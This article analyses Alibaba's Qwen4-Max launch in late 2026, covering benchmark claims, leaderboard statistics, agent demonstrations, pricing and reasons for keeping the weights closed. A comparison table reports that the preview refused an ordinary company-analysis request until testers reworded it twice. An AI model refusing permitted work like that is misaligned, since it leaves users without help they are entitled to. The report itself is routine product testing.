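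## November 2026: Alibaba's test results and the independent rankings

Alibaba published Qwen4-Max's scores on 16 benchmarks at launch, and the model came first on four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on each of the other twelve, according to Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Four first places is about what each of four equally good models would get, but Alibaba chose the tests, and the count doesn't show how far behind Qwen4-Max was on the rest.

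### Two coding tests with opposite results

DeepSWE 1.1 measures software engineering. In tests of this kind, an agent gets a program's source code and a description of a fault or missing feature. It edits the code, and automatic checks test whether the program now does what it should. Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers a wider range of work at the command line, such as installing software, processing files or repairing a misconfigured machine. Its checks test the state of the machine after the agent has finished.

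Stan gives these scores, which the business site FourWeekMBA took from Alibaba's charts:

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 | 59.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 | | 67.2 |

The DeepSWE score is much higher than the 56.6 that Qwen3.8-Max got in August. It is also above the best American score in Alibaba's August table, 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by November.

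The lead of 1.5 points over Opus 5.5 is too small to settle which model is better. On a test with 100 tasks, it would be one or two tasks. The choice of harness could also produce a lead of that size. In August, Alibaba ran its own model on DeepSWE in two harnesses and reported the better result. Suppose that both harnesses are equally good and that chance moves each score by about 2 points (the standard deviation). The better of the two scores is then too high by an average of

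2 / √π ≈ 1.1 points,

which is most of the lead. Alibaba may have tested Qwen4-Max differently, but a reader would need to know the procedure before making anything of 1.5 points.

The gaps on Terminal-Bench are much wider. Qwen4-Max trails Opus 5.5 by 11.1 points and Kimi K3.1 by 18.7, differences that chance is unlikely to explain. Alibaba also had no reason to choose test conditions that made its own model look worse, so this result is more convincing than the narrow win on DeepSWE.

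The score of 48.5 is not comparable with the 86.6 that Qwen3.8-Max got in August, because the earlier score is from a different version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Alibaba compared the two models directly on Work360, and Qwen4-Max scored higher.

### The missing rivals

Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger Anthropic model than Opus 5.5, is not among the models that led on the other twelve tests. Alibaba almost certainly left it out, since it would be surprising if Fable 5.2 had been included and won none of them. The model was already available, and SmartHome Kompass's *Qwen4-Max* (2026), published on launch day, names it as one of the models clearly ahead of Alibaba's.

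Alibaba had a better excuse for leaving out OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which came out in mid-November, at about the same time as Qwen4-Max. Users were comparing GPT-6.2 Sol with Qwen4-Max by 17 November, but Alibaba would have needed access to the models before the 16th to run 16 benchmarks. Its table therefore compares Qwen4-Max with strong models from the autumn, but not with the strongest ones on sale by the end of that week.

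### Did Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding?

According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), Alibaba said Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks and outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other outlets repeated this within hours. The headline of EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) called Fable 5.1 just "Claude", although Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench.

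These reports all trace back to one statement by Alibaba and cite coding benchmarks in general without naming one. The claim can't be based on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi was far ahead (assuming "Kimi K3.1" in Alibaba's chart is the Pro version), and it may not be based on Alibaba's table at all. Fable 5.1 is not among the leaders in that table either, but it had beaten GPT-6 Astra on an independent coding test in September, so Alibaba probably left it out as well.

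The best match is Code Arena, an outside ranking based on human votes. 一水 reports that Qwen4-Max scored 1,750 points on Code Arena's web development board and ranked sixth in the world, directly below GPT-6 Astra and directly above Claude Fable 5.1. That fits both "near the top" and the comparison with Fable 5.1. It would fit completely if Kimi K3.1 Pro also ranked below Qwen4-Max on that board.

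If this is the source, Stan is wrong to describe the scores behind this claim as Alibaba's own, since outsiders cast the votes. But the claim would then cover only building websites and web apps, where Qwen4-Max has a narrow lead over Fable 5.1. Alibaba could also have meant its DeepSWE result, which it measured itself. Neither result would show that Qwen4-Max is better at programming in general.

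### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-Max 43 points on version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026) reported the score on launch day. The table also includes the scores 一水 gives for other models and the score 智东西 reported in December for the small open Qwen4 model.

| Model | Weights | Intelligence Index |
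|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | 34 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open | 25 |

SmartHome Kompass puts the leading Western models, including Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60 to 65 points. The article was written with the help of AI, so the range is best treated as approximate.

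Qwen4-Max scores 43 on the November version of the Artificial Analysis index, nine points more than its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 34. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 in August, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. The August version was a composite of nine evaluations, on which Qwen3.8-Max cost an average of $1.13 per task. On the November version, the same model costs $10.02 per task. Alibaba had not raised its prices, so the new tasks must involve far more reading and writing.

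Qwen4-Max is 16 points behind Opus 5.5 on the new version of the index, compared with 25 for Qwen3.8-Max. The index gives its four areas equal weight, so Qwen4-Max could be 16 points behind in every area, or level in two and 32 points behind in the other two. For a buyer who needs the model for one kind of work, the score for that area is more useful than the average.

### How rankings by human vote work

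Code Arena uses blind votes, as Chatbot Arena does, but people vote on web pages and apps that the models have built. The site then calculates ratings that fit all the votes as well as possible. A difference of d points between two models corresponds to an expected share of wins for the higher-rated one of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With equal ratings, this gives 50%. A model that wins 60 comparisons out of 100 is about 70 points ahead.

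Qwen4-Max ranks sixth for front-end programming with 1,750 points. Little more than two months earlier, in early September, Qwen3.8-Max-0902 was first with 1,691. If both ratings come from the same board and the scale has not shifted, the 59-point difference means that Qwen4-Max should win about 58 in 100 comparisons against the older model.

Chance can decide the order of adjacent models on such a leaderboard. If a new model has won half of 1,000 votes against its nearest rival, the 95% margin of error on its share of wins is about 3 percentage points, or 22 rating points, so the two could easily change places the following week. In practice, a rating also draws on votes against other models, which narrows the margin somewhat.

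DesignArena, another outside ranking, placed Qwen4-Max fourth for slides and fifth for spreadsheets among agents doing design work. In spreadsheets it was 30 places and 379 points above Qwen3.7-Max, which was only half a year old. By the same formula, Qwen4-Max would win about 90 of 100 comparisons between the two. Agent Arena ranked Qwen4-Max 14th, so a high rank for making documents doesn't imply a high rank for all agent work.

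### Why voters and automatic checks disagree

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on Code Arena and Qwen4-Max sixth, but they are 14 points apart on the Intelligence Index. These results can both be right because the two rankings measure different things.

Web development is one kind of programming, and voters see its results directly. Suppose a user asks for an online order form. One model produces an attractive page that miscalculates sales tax for some customers, and the other produces a plain page that gets every total right. After clicking around for a minute, many voters would choose the first page. An automatic check of the totals would fail that page, but it would not detect that people don't want to use the second one.

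Taste strongly influenced the informal comparisons that 一水 collected after the launch. Users had several models animate a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular test of drawing with code. One person preferred Opus 5.5's version to those by Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol, but commenters disagreed about which was best. Another acknowledged that the picture by Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had more detail but preferred Qwen4-Max's for its relaxed mood, which an automatic check would not have scored.

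Votes are still useful for judging slides, websites and illustrations, because popular appeal is a large part of what customers are paying for. They are much less useful for judging a repair to a payment system or an answer in chemistry, where voters may not be able to see a mistake.

### The choice of tests

A model's rank can differ widely between indexes from the same testing firm. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.8-Max fifth on its Intelligence Index but first in the world on its Agentic Index, which covers only work with tools. 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单* reports Agentic Index scores of 55.4 for Qwen3.8-Max and 50.1 for Kimi K3.

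A benchmark from November shows the same problem in newer models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter less there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on 26 November, but they call it bad at software engineering, so the overall ranking would mislead a company looking for a programming assistant. The results within each field are less certain than the total, because a field has only about 19 tasks on average and each is worth around five points.

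### Harness and thinking budget

Some tests score a model and its harness as a single entry. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents one from September, before Qwen4-Max came out. Eight such combinations worked on ten tasks from companies' private code, so the models can't have seen the solutions on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

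Each combination had eight attempts at each of the ten tasks, or 80 of the test's 640 attempts. The winner's 38.8% corresponds to 31 successes. If the 80 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. It is probably larger, because the attempts share only ten tasks, and a combination that happens to suit two of them gains a lot. Specific Labs made the tasks realistic, which meant having few of them. A result like this can show that a combination is strong, but not that the model alone is the best.

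The thinking budget, meaning the time and tokens a model may use, can matter as much as the harness. Take an invented agent that has a 30% chance of fixing a program on each try and can tell whether the fix has worked. Its success rate depends on how many tries it can afford:

- one try: 30%
- two tries: 1 − 0.7² = 51%
- three tries: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

An agent stopped after one try would thus look less than half as capable as the same agent allowed three. A tight limit also favors models that write briefly, because they can fit more tries into the same number of tokens.

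This matters for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Qwen4-Max used about half as many tokens as its predecessor. According to DoNews, Alibaba measured the savings at equal performance, so they don't show how much better the new model would do if it used as many tokens as the old one. Part of the gap to Kimi K3.1 could exist because Alibaba trained its model to stop early. Testing Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 at several token limits would show whether this is the case, and anyone can do so because Qwen4-Max's API and Kimi's weights are public.

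### Qwen4-Max among Chinese and open-weight models

SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests AI models' general ability in Chinese, ranked Qwen4-Max joint first among Chinese models on 18 November, alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4. According to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Hy4 61.01. SuperCLUE treats differences of less than one point as ties.

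That rule is sensible and would improve many other rankings. Without it, Alibaba could have claimed first place with a lead of only 0.15 points.

Kimi has the better record overall. It is level with Qwen4-Max on SuperCLUE, three points ahead on the Intelligence Index and almost 19 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. A slightly different mix of tests could erase the lead on the Index. The Terminal-Bench lead is stronger evidence because it comes from a difficult agent benchmark and Alibaba itself reported it. The main advantage of Qwen4-Max is its lower price.

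Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, so the strongest downloadable model from China did better on these tests than Alibaba's closed one. Kimi has also stayed ahead of other open-weight models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December.

Alibaba's own open models have fallen further behind the best open model. In August, Qwen3.8-Max was two points behind Kimi K3, the leader at the time. On the November version of the index, it is 12 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-35B-A3B is 21 points behind, which is unsurprising given its size. If Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max's weights, the model would have been a close second to Kimi among the open-weight models listed here, about where Qwen3.8-Max stood in August.

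## November 2026: the model presented as a teammate

Alibaba titled its launch post for Qwen4-Max "Your New Teammate Has Arrived", according to 雷峰网's *阿里的 Qwen4-Max 能当我们的炒股搭子吗？* (2026). 光子星球's *实测Qwen4-Max* (2026) describes the pitch as a new AI colleague available around the clock. The model is meant to take on a long job, use the same professional software as people, and hand over a finished file instead of advice.

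Alibaba illustrated this with demonstrations in 3D modelling, games, manufacturing, finance, law, medicine and scientific research, which Park lists in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. DoNews names some of the software, including Blender for 3D modelling and the Unity and Unreal engines for games, but gives a measured result only for manufacturing. Journalists have since tried similar tasks, and their accounts give more detail about instructions, human help and failures.

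### How an agent works through a long task

An agent works in a loop: it plans, uses a tool, checks the result and revises its work until the job is finished or the harness stops it. On launch day, testers from 光子星球 gave an agent in QwenWork, Alibaba's office app, a written brief for a 3D action game about a polar bear samurai, to be made with the free game engine Godot 4. They supplied no artwork or code.

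1. The engine's download timed out, so the model switched to another server and resumed the download there.
2. It wrote the game, ran it and took screenshots.
3. The screenshots revealed a wrong camera setting, which the model corrected.
4. It confirmed that the game ran in a browser and published it online.

The testers found the first version too hard and asked for six changes. The model made all six, fixed two faults they had not mentioned, and cut the game's files from 14 megabytes to 253 kilobytes. It also wrote a program that played the game from the start and beat the boss.

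Checking matters more as jobs get longer. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checks, the chance of a faultless result is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the model finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. Image input helps the model find mistakes because it can look at a game or a slide as well as read its code. But a check covers only what it measures. For example, the automatic player showed that the game could be won but didn't test whether a person would enjoy it.

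### Games and 3D scenes

Games are popular at model launches because they make good videos and test several skills at once, such as programming, spatial understanding and keeping track of what the player has done. 爱范儿's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026) gives these reasons but warns that a working prototype is not a commercial game, and that the audience also needs to see the retries, costs and failures behind it.

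The first reviews of the preview show how much the verdict depends on the comparison. 新智元's *阿里新一代大模型曝光* (2026) enthusiastically praised a dungeon game and an animated marble machine. Its praise for the dungeon was mostly for the torchlight, brickwork and screen layout, which are weak evidence of how well the game plays. A day later, 硅星人's *实测Qwen 4 Max* (2026) tested the preview with prompts that others had already used on rival models, and was more critical.

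One prompt asked for a single-file browser game in which the player steers a paper plane through glowing rings for 60 seconds. The preview's game worked from start to finish and was about as good as Claude Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2's version had more detailed islands and gave extra points for hitting the centre of a ring.

The preview did much worse when asked to paint a quiet, sunlit room using only code. The light from the window was attractive, but the corners had harsh black lines and the floor looked like a stage set. Pictures by Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were clearly better. The comparison with Fable was somewhat unfair, though, because a user had chosen its picture to show off, and it had taken three hours to render.

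硅星人 also asked the model to create a cinematic Blender scene of a repair dock for giant ships in orbit around Jupiter. An agent can use Python scripts to create the shapes, materials, lights and camera in Blender, then inspect the rendered image and revise the script. 硅星人 told the model to do all of this and save the project without asking for design decisions. If Blender would not run, the model had to say so rather than present an unexecuted script as finished work. 硅星人's headline verdict on the whole test was that Qwen had improved at code and 3D, but had slightly weak taste and was still far behind Fable 5.2.

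### Manufacturing, finance, law and medicine

Alibaba's manufacturing demonstrations covered planning a car production line and writing the programs that tell a machine how to cut a part. According to DoNews, the human work needed to program one part fell from about 475 minutes to 24.

That saving is so large that the model would not need to succeed often. Suppose an engineer spends 24 minutes on each attempt and programs the part by hand whenever the attempt fails. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the average time per part is

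24 + (1 − p) × 475 minutes.

This is less than 475 minutes whenever p is above 24/475, or about 5%. The calculation holds only if the 24 minutes include enough checking to catch every bad program, because a bad program that reaches the machine could ruin the part or break a tool.

In the finance demonstration, the model used 90 tools to collect data from several markets. It analysed derivatives based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and produced a spreadsheet and editable slides with a source for every figure. 雷峰网 gave a similar task to Qwen4-Max and three other Chinese models: Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four ran in the same harness on the same computer, with the same frozen market data. The testers ran Qwen4-Max a second time at its "xhigh" reasoning effort.

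All five runs got the main numbers right and delivered every file. But when the testers opened the spreadsheets in Excel and recalculated them, only the one from Qwen4-Max at its default setting had no error messages. The other four had cells that showed "#NAME?", which means Excel did not recognise something in the formula. One of these four, a spreadsheet with 9,247 formulas, came from Qwen4-Max at the higher effort. Since Qwen4-Max produced both a clean file and a faulty one, the clean file is weak evidence that it is more reliable than its rivals.

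Qwen4-Max cost 30.5 yuan for four tasks, nearly nine times as much as DeepSeek. The difference is only about 27 yuan, or $4, so Qwen4-Max would be worth the higher price if it saved an analyst a few minutes of corrections. A larger test by the testing firm Vals gives a better idea of how often such work contains errors. Qwen4-Max correctly answered 66.68% of about 450 private questions about American companies' filings, the best result of these four models.

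Mistakes are harder to notice in legal due diligence, another of Alibaba's demonstrations. Before a company buys another, its lawyers check the target's contracts for risks, such as a clause that lets a major customer leave after a change of ownership. If a model misses that clause, its report can still look complete, and a lawyer would have to reread the contracts to find the mistake. Qwen4-Max scored only 21.3 on a benchmark for legal agents, though this was the highest score in Alibaba's comparison.

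Alibaba also showed the model helping doctors with critically ill patients. A convincing treatment plan may still be wrong for the patient, so a hospital would have to compare decisions and outcomes with and without the model to establish that it is useful.

### Delivering a draft first

Alibaba calls its way of handling long tasks Live Delivery. With the open-source Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin, the model quickly produces a first draft and keeps improving it while the user comments, as Deutscher explains. Normally, users see nothing until an agent has finished.

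Live Delivery limits the time lost when the model misunderstands a task. If a market report takes eight hours and the model has picked the wrong country, the user normally loses all eight. A draft after 30 minutes lets the user correct the mistake early, but someone has to be there to read it. A model working overnight gets no corrections until morning, so Live Delivery helps least with the round-the-clock work that Alibaba advertises.

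It also makes results harder to interpret. The polar bear game improved after six comments from people who had played it, so the second version depended partly on their judgement as well as on the model.

### What QwenWork and Qoder add

QwenWork and Qoder are harnesses for Qwen4-Max in everyday use. Qoder is for programmers, and its users tried Qwen4-Max-Preview for several days under the name "Qoduck" before Alibaba revealed what it was. QwenWork is for office work. Version 2.0, released on 9 November, connects to group chats and documents in DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service. Users can mark the part of a document or slide they want changed and set tasks to start automatically when a certain message arrives. Some of these tasks run even when the user's computer is off.

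钛媒体's *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？* describes how a team organising a conference tried QwenWork at 198 yuan per person per month. When a colleague wrote about the merchandise in the group chat, QwenWork acknowledged the message and sent the tester a list of changes, affected tasks and risks. It also combined two colleagues' comments on some slides into four corrections. The testers found this useful but had to leave the chat and open QwenWork to start a job.

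They then compared the app with WorkBuddy, Tencent's rival product, which had 32.4 million monthly users in September to QwenWork's 7.9 million. The new model was faster but less dependable:

| Task | Qwen4-Max-Preview in QwenWork | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how news about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive might affect the company | Refused until the testers had reworded the request twice, then took 11 minutes | WorkBuddy took 13 minutes and went deeper; Qwen3.8-Max took almost two hours |
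| Advertising plan for a snack brand | Proposed hiring a singer whom a competitor had already signed | Qwen3.8-Max had noticed the competitor's deal and planned around it |
| Bags, magnets and other merchandise | Clear product pictures, but less attractive than its predecessor's | WorkBuddy made a full presentation, with more explanation than the testers wanted |

The choice of singer is the most worrying of these mistakes. The plan was complete and plausible, and a manager who did not know about the competitor's deal could easily have approved it. The older model avoided this mistake, so a newer model with better test scores can still do worse on a particular job. These tests used the preview, and Alibaba may have fixed some faults before the full release five days later.

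### The long runs of August

Alibaba's most detailed evidence for long independent work comes from the previous model, Qwen3.8-Max. The Decoder reports that the model spent 16 days building a command-line program called oh-my-cli. It turned users' requests into tasks, then wrote and tested the code. By 30 July it had made 265 sets of changes without human help.

The harness organised much of the work. According to Alibaba's release notes, reposted by Tabbit, each task moved through fixed stages, from "ready" to "leased" to "active", while separate programs assigned tasks, monitored progress and handled interruptions. The model therefore did not have to keep 16 days of work in its context window. The project's history is public on GitHub, so programmers can judge the quality of the 265 changes.

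In another run, Qwen3.8-Max received a research paper on choosing training data for language models, but none of the researchers' code. Over about 125 hours it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six main results. This is impressive, and fairly easy to judge because the paper contained the numbers to aim for.

The model then tried 18 ideas of its own, and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics. This second result is much less certain. If chance shifts each score by about 1.5 points (the standard deviation), the best of 18 ideas that are no better than the original will still look better by an average of

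1.8 × 1.5 ≈ 2.7 points.

A test of the winning idea on new problems would settle whether the improvement was real.

The other August runs also gave the model a number to improve:

- In a contest to identify what customers want from their messages and pictures, it raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853 in 45 submissions over 24 hours, ahead of 458 of 526 human teams.
- It reduced a circuit for encryption from 8,298 logic gates to 678 in about 500 rounds.
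- In a simulated year of running online shops, it turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252.

A model can work on such tasks for days because every attempt produces a score, and it can discard changes that make the score worse. Legal reviews and advertising plans have no such score, so these runs are weak evidence that Qwen4-Max could do that kind of work unsupervised for as long.

### What a fair trial would measure

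A demonstration proves that a result is possible, but the company chooses which one to show. If a model succeeds at a task only 10% of the time, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success to film:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%.

Outside tests don't rely on examples the company selected, but they are often too small to measure reliability. 光子星球 reported usable results on all four of its tasks: the game, an interactive web page, a rough 3D preview of a film scene and a set of slides. A model that succeeds on 60% of such tasks would still pass all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

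A fair trial of the Blender demonstration, for example, would fix the instruction, the harness and the spending limit in advance and run the task 20 times from scratch. Professional 3D artists would judge the files, including some made by human artists given the same brief, without knowing who or what had made each one. The testers would count every failure and record the running time, the cost and each minute of human help, including time spent finding mistakes. If 14 of the 20 scenes were good enough to use, the success rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Even this rough estimate would be more useful to a studio than a flawless video, because the studio could use it to work out roughly how many scenes it would have to redo.

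## November and December 2026: why the weights were withheld, and what follows

Alibaba gave no reason for withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max. According to Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, its launch post ends by saying that Max is only the first Qwen4 model and promising smaller open-source models from the same lineage. The post does not mention releasing Max's weights, and it gives no sizes or dates for the smaller models.

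This doesn't rule out a later release. But in August, Alibaba promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max when it announced the hosted model, and it published them nine days after opening the API. By 4 December, Qwen4-Max had been on sale for 18 days, and Alibaba had not promised to release the weights.

Alibaba presented its September-quarter results on 19 November. According to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026), chief executive Eddie Wu said in his prepared remarks that Qwen4-Max was among the world's leading models for coding and agent tasks. He also said that in December Apple would launch a version of Apple Intelligence integrated with Qwen for Chinese users. He did not mention weights in these remarks.

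Wu came closest to giving a reason for withholding the weights when he discussed whether models or applications would matter more in the future. 每日经济新闻's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭* (2026) reports that he doubted an app could keep its users in the long run without a distinctive, stronger model, and that he said apps built on the same model were very easy to replace. This is an argument for having a model that competitors can't use. But Wu was not talking about Qwen4-Max's weights, so it is an inference that he had them in mind.

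### The first downloadable Qwen4 model

When Park checked on 17 November, there were no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face. Qwen published Qwen4-35B-A3B there on 4 December, along with its FP8 version. Unlike the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, the small model accepts images and video. TechNode reports that its context window of more than a million tokens is native, so users don't have to extend it.

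The model is strong for its size. 智东西 compares Alibaba's scores for it with those of Flash-Next, the 125-billion-parameter model from August:

| Benchmark | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (medical reasoning) | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (software engineering) | 16.1 | 27.1 |

Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved, the small open model fails 38 tasks in 100 and Qwen4-Max fails 24. The open model is therefore a usable substitute for some programming work, but it fails over 50% more tasks. The gap is wider on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the open model scores 25 and Qwen4-Max scores 43.

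The Qwen team said more open models should follow, according to Faisal's report. EconoTimes mentions an earlier Alibaba roadmap that listed Flash, Plus and a 27-billion-parameter model for local use. Only the last description implies downloadable weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed, so it could also limit a Qwen4-Plus to the API.

### Cloud revenue and rival hosts

The simplest commercial reason for withholding the weights is that a competing host doesn't have to recover the cost of developing the model. Suppose Alibaba sells 100 trillion tokens a month at an average of $0.80 per million, and running the model costs $0.50 per million. That leaves $30 million a month for research and training. If a rival with the same running costs offers the model for $0.60, Alibaba has to match that price or lose customers. Matching it would leave only $10 million a month, even if every customer stayed.

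Alibaba has financial reasons to worry about this. The division that contains its AI laboratory and Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. It therefore spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan it took in. Alibaba as a whole had free cash flow of negative 34.5 billion yuan, and Wu did not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

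The cloud division is doing much better. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that its revenue from outside customers grew 64% in a year. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or 49% of the recurring revenue from those customers. This is a large business to protect, but the AI figure covers more than access to Qwen. Other AI laboratories rent Alibaba's computers to train and run their own models, and Alibaba would also earn money from a customer who ran an open Qwen model on a server rented from Alibaba.

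The same results contain evidence against the commercial explanation. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August, so they were available for a little over half of the September quarter. Cloud revenue still grew by 53% year on year, up from 45% in the previous quarter. Open weights evidently did no serious immediate damage, although the licence restricted large hosts and few companies had suitable hardware. Wu also expects demand for computing to exceed supply for several years. While Alibaba's servers are full, rival hosts mostly serve customers Alibaba could not have served.

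Nor does Alibaba seem to charge much extra for exclusivity. Its price list allows a rough comparison between the closed model and the small open one, which any host may offer:

| Price in China | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | 0.4 yuan | 10 yuan |
| Output, per million tokens | 2.4 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Active parameters | 3.8 billion | 71 billion |
| Input price per billion active parameters | 0.11 yuan | 0.14 yuan |
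| Output price per billion active parameters | 0.63 yuan | 0.42 yuan |

Qwen4-Max costs about a third more per unit of computation for input and about a third less for output. The comparison leaves out the cost of storing a much larger model, but it shows no sign of a large markup. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably limits what Alibaba can charge, because dissatisfied customers could switch to it.

Exclusivity may matter more for Alibaba's applications. In September, QwenWork had about a quarter as many monthly users as WorkBuddy, Tencent's rival office assistant. If Qwen4-Max had open weights and a permissive licence, Tencent could put the model into WorkBuddy, and QwenWork would lose its main distinction. Wu described this situation on the call. Alibaba was already concerned about it in August, since the Qwen3.8-Max licence requires large companies to get permission before using the model in an "AI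 work assistant".

The best objection to this explanation is that Alibaba could have used the same licence again. But a licence protects a model only if its owner can detect violations and enforce the terms in court. A competitor might run a modified copy under another name, or in a country where a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Alibaba avoids these problems by keeping the weights on its own servers.

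### Is there a technical lead to protect?

Withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max can't keep its main ideas secret, because Alibaba published them before the model came out. The August paper explains QSA, the gated residual branches and the n-gram table, and outsiders now have a working example from the same family in Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Withholding the weights protects the results of training. A laboratory that reads the paper still has to collect data, build practice environments for agents and pay for a long training run. With the weights, it could skip most of this and continue training Alibaba's finished model on its own data. The files would also reveal settings that Alibaba left out of its launch post, such as the number of layers and experts.

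Open weights would also make it easier to distill Qwen4-Max, which means training another model on its outputs. A competitor can already collect its answers through the API, unless Alibaba's terms or technical limits prevent it, but an answer shows only the token generated at each step. If the model gives three possible words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, someone who sees only the generated words would need about 860 repetitions to estimate the 10% to within two percentage points. Someone with the weights could calculate the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at once, which would give the new model much more to learn from.

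However, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores three points higher than Qwen4-Max on the Intelligence Index, and its weights have been available since 4 November. A rival looking for a strong Chinese model to develop further would probably start with Kimi. Alibaba may have a lead in efficiency, since Qwen4-Max's output tokens cost less than half as much as Kimi's. Protecting that lead is a plausible motive for withholding the weights, but it would be a stronger one if Qwen4-Max were the best model in China.

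### Misuse and security

EconoTimes, drawing on Bloomberg's report, says Alibaba added protections to Qwen4-Max amid concern about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models. Stan reports that Alibaba also filtered the training data and did extra safety training. Keeping the weights closed is consistent with these measures, since it lets Alibaba add controls on its own servers.

Alibaba did not present the closed weights as a safety measure, although the launch post was an obvious place to do so. EconoTimes reports that Moonshot had adjusted its safeguards. Moonshot still published its weights afterwards, so a company can share Alibaba's concern without withholding its weights.

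The safety benefit of withholding the weights depends on how much an attacker could do with Qwen4-Max that they couldn't already do with other downloadable models. Kimi K3.1, which is downloadable, scores well above Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The benchmark doesn't measure hacking, but hacking involves a lot of command-line work. An attacker with enough hardware to run Qwen4-Max could probably run Kimi too, and would often prefer it.

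Withholding the weights arguably has some safety benefit, even if a model of similar strength is already available. Two such models don't have the same weaknesses, so an attacker with both may be able to use one to solve problems the other can't. Each additional model also gives people another set of safeguards to remove. But this argument doesn't explain why Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August and left it online after Cohere's report in October.

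A statement by DeepSeek makes the safety explanation somewhat more credible for Chinese companies in general. According to Faisal, DeepSeek said on 3 December that it might stop releasing its most powerful models because of safety fears. TechNode's headline describes this as setting safety conditions for the release. People at Alibaba may have had similar worries, but this is a guess, since Alibaba has not said under what conditions it would release or withhold a model.

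### American chip rules and the dispute over distillation

A new American export rule took effect on 19 November, three days after Qwen4-Max launched. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had used such data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them.

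According to 饶, Wu said on the same day that the new export rules would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027 and that he expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% that year. He also said Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity, which he had set in September at 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032.

The chip rules don't clearly favour either keeping or releasing the weights. A shortage of chips could be a reason to keep them. If Alibaba can't add as many servers as it planned, it needs to earn more from those it has, and an exclusive model helps to attract customers who pay well. But a shortage is also a reason to release the weights, because foreign companies could then run Qwen4-Max on their own chips, and Alibaba could collect licence fees from customers it had no capacity to serve.

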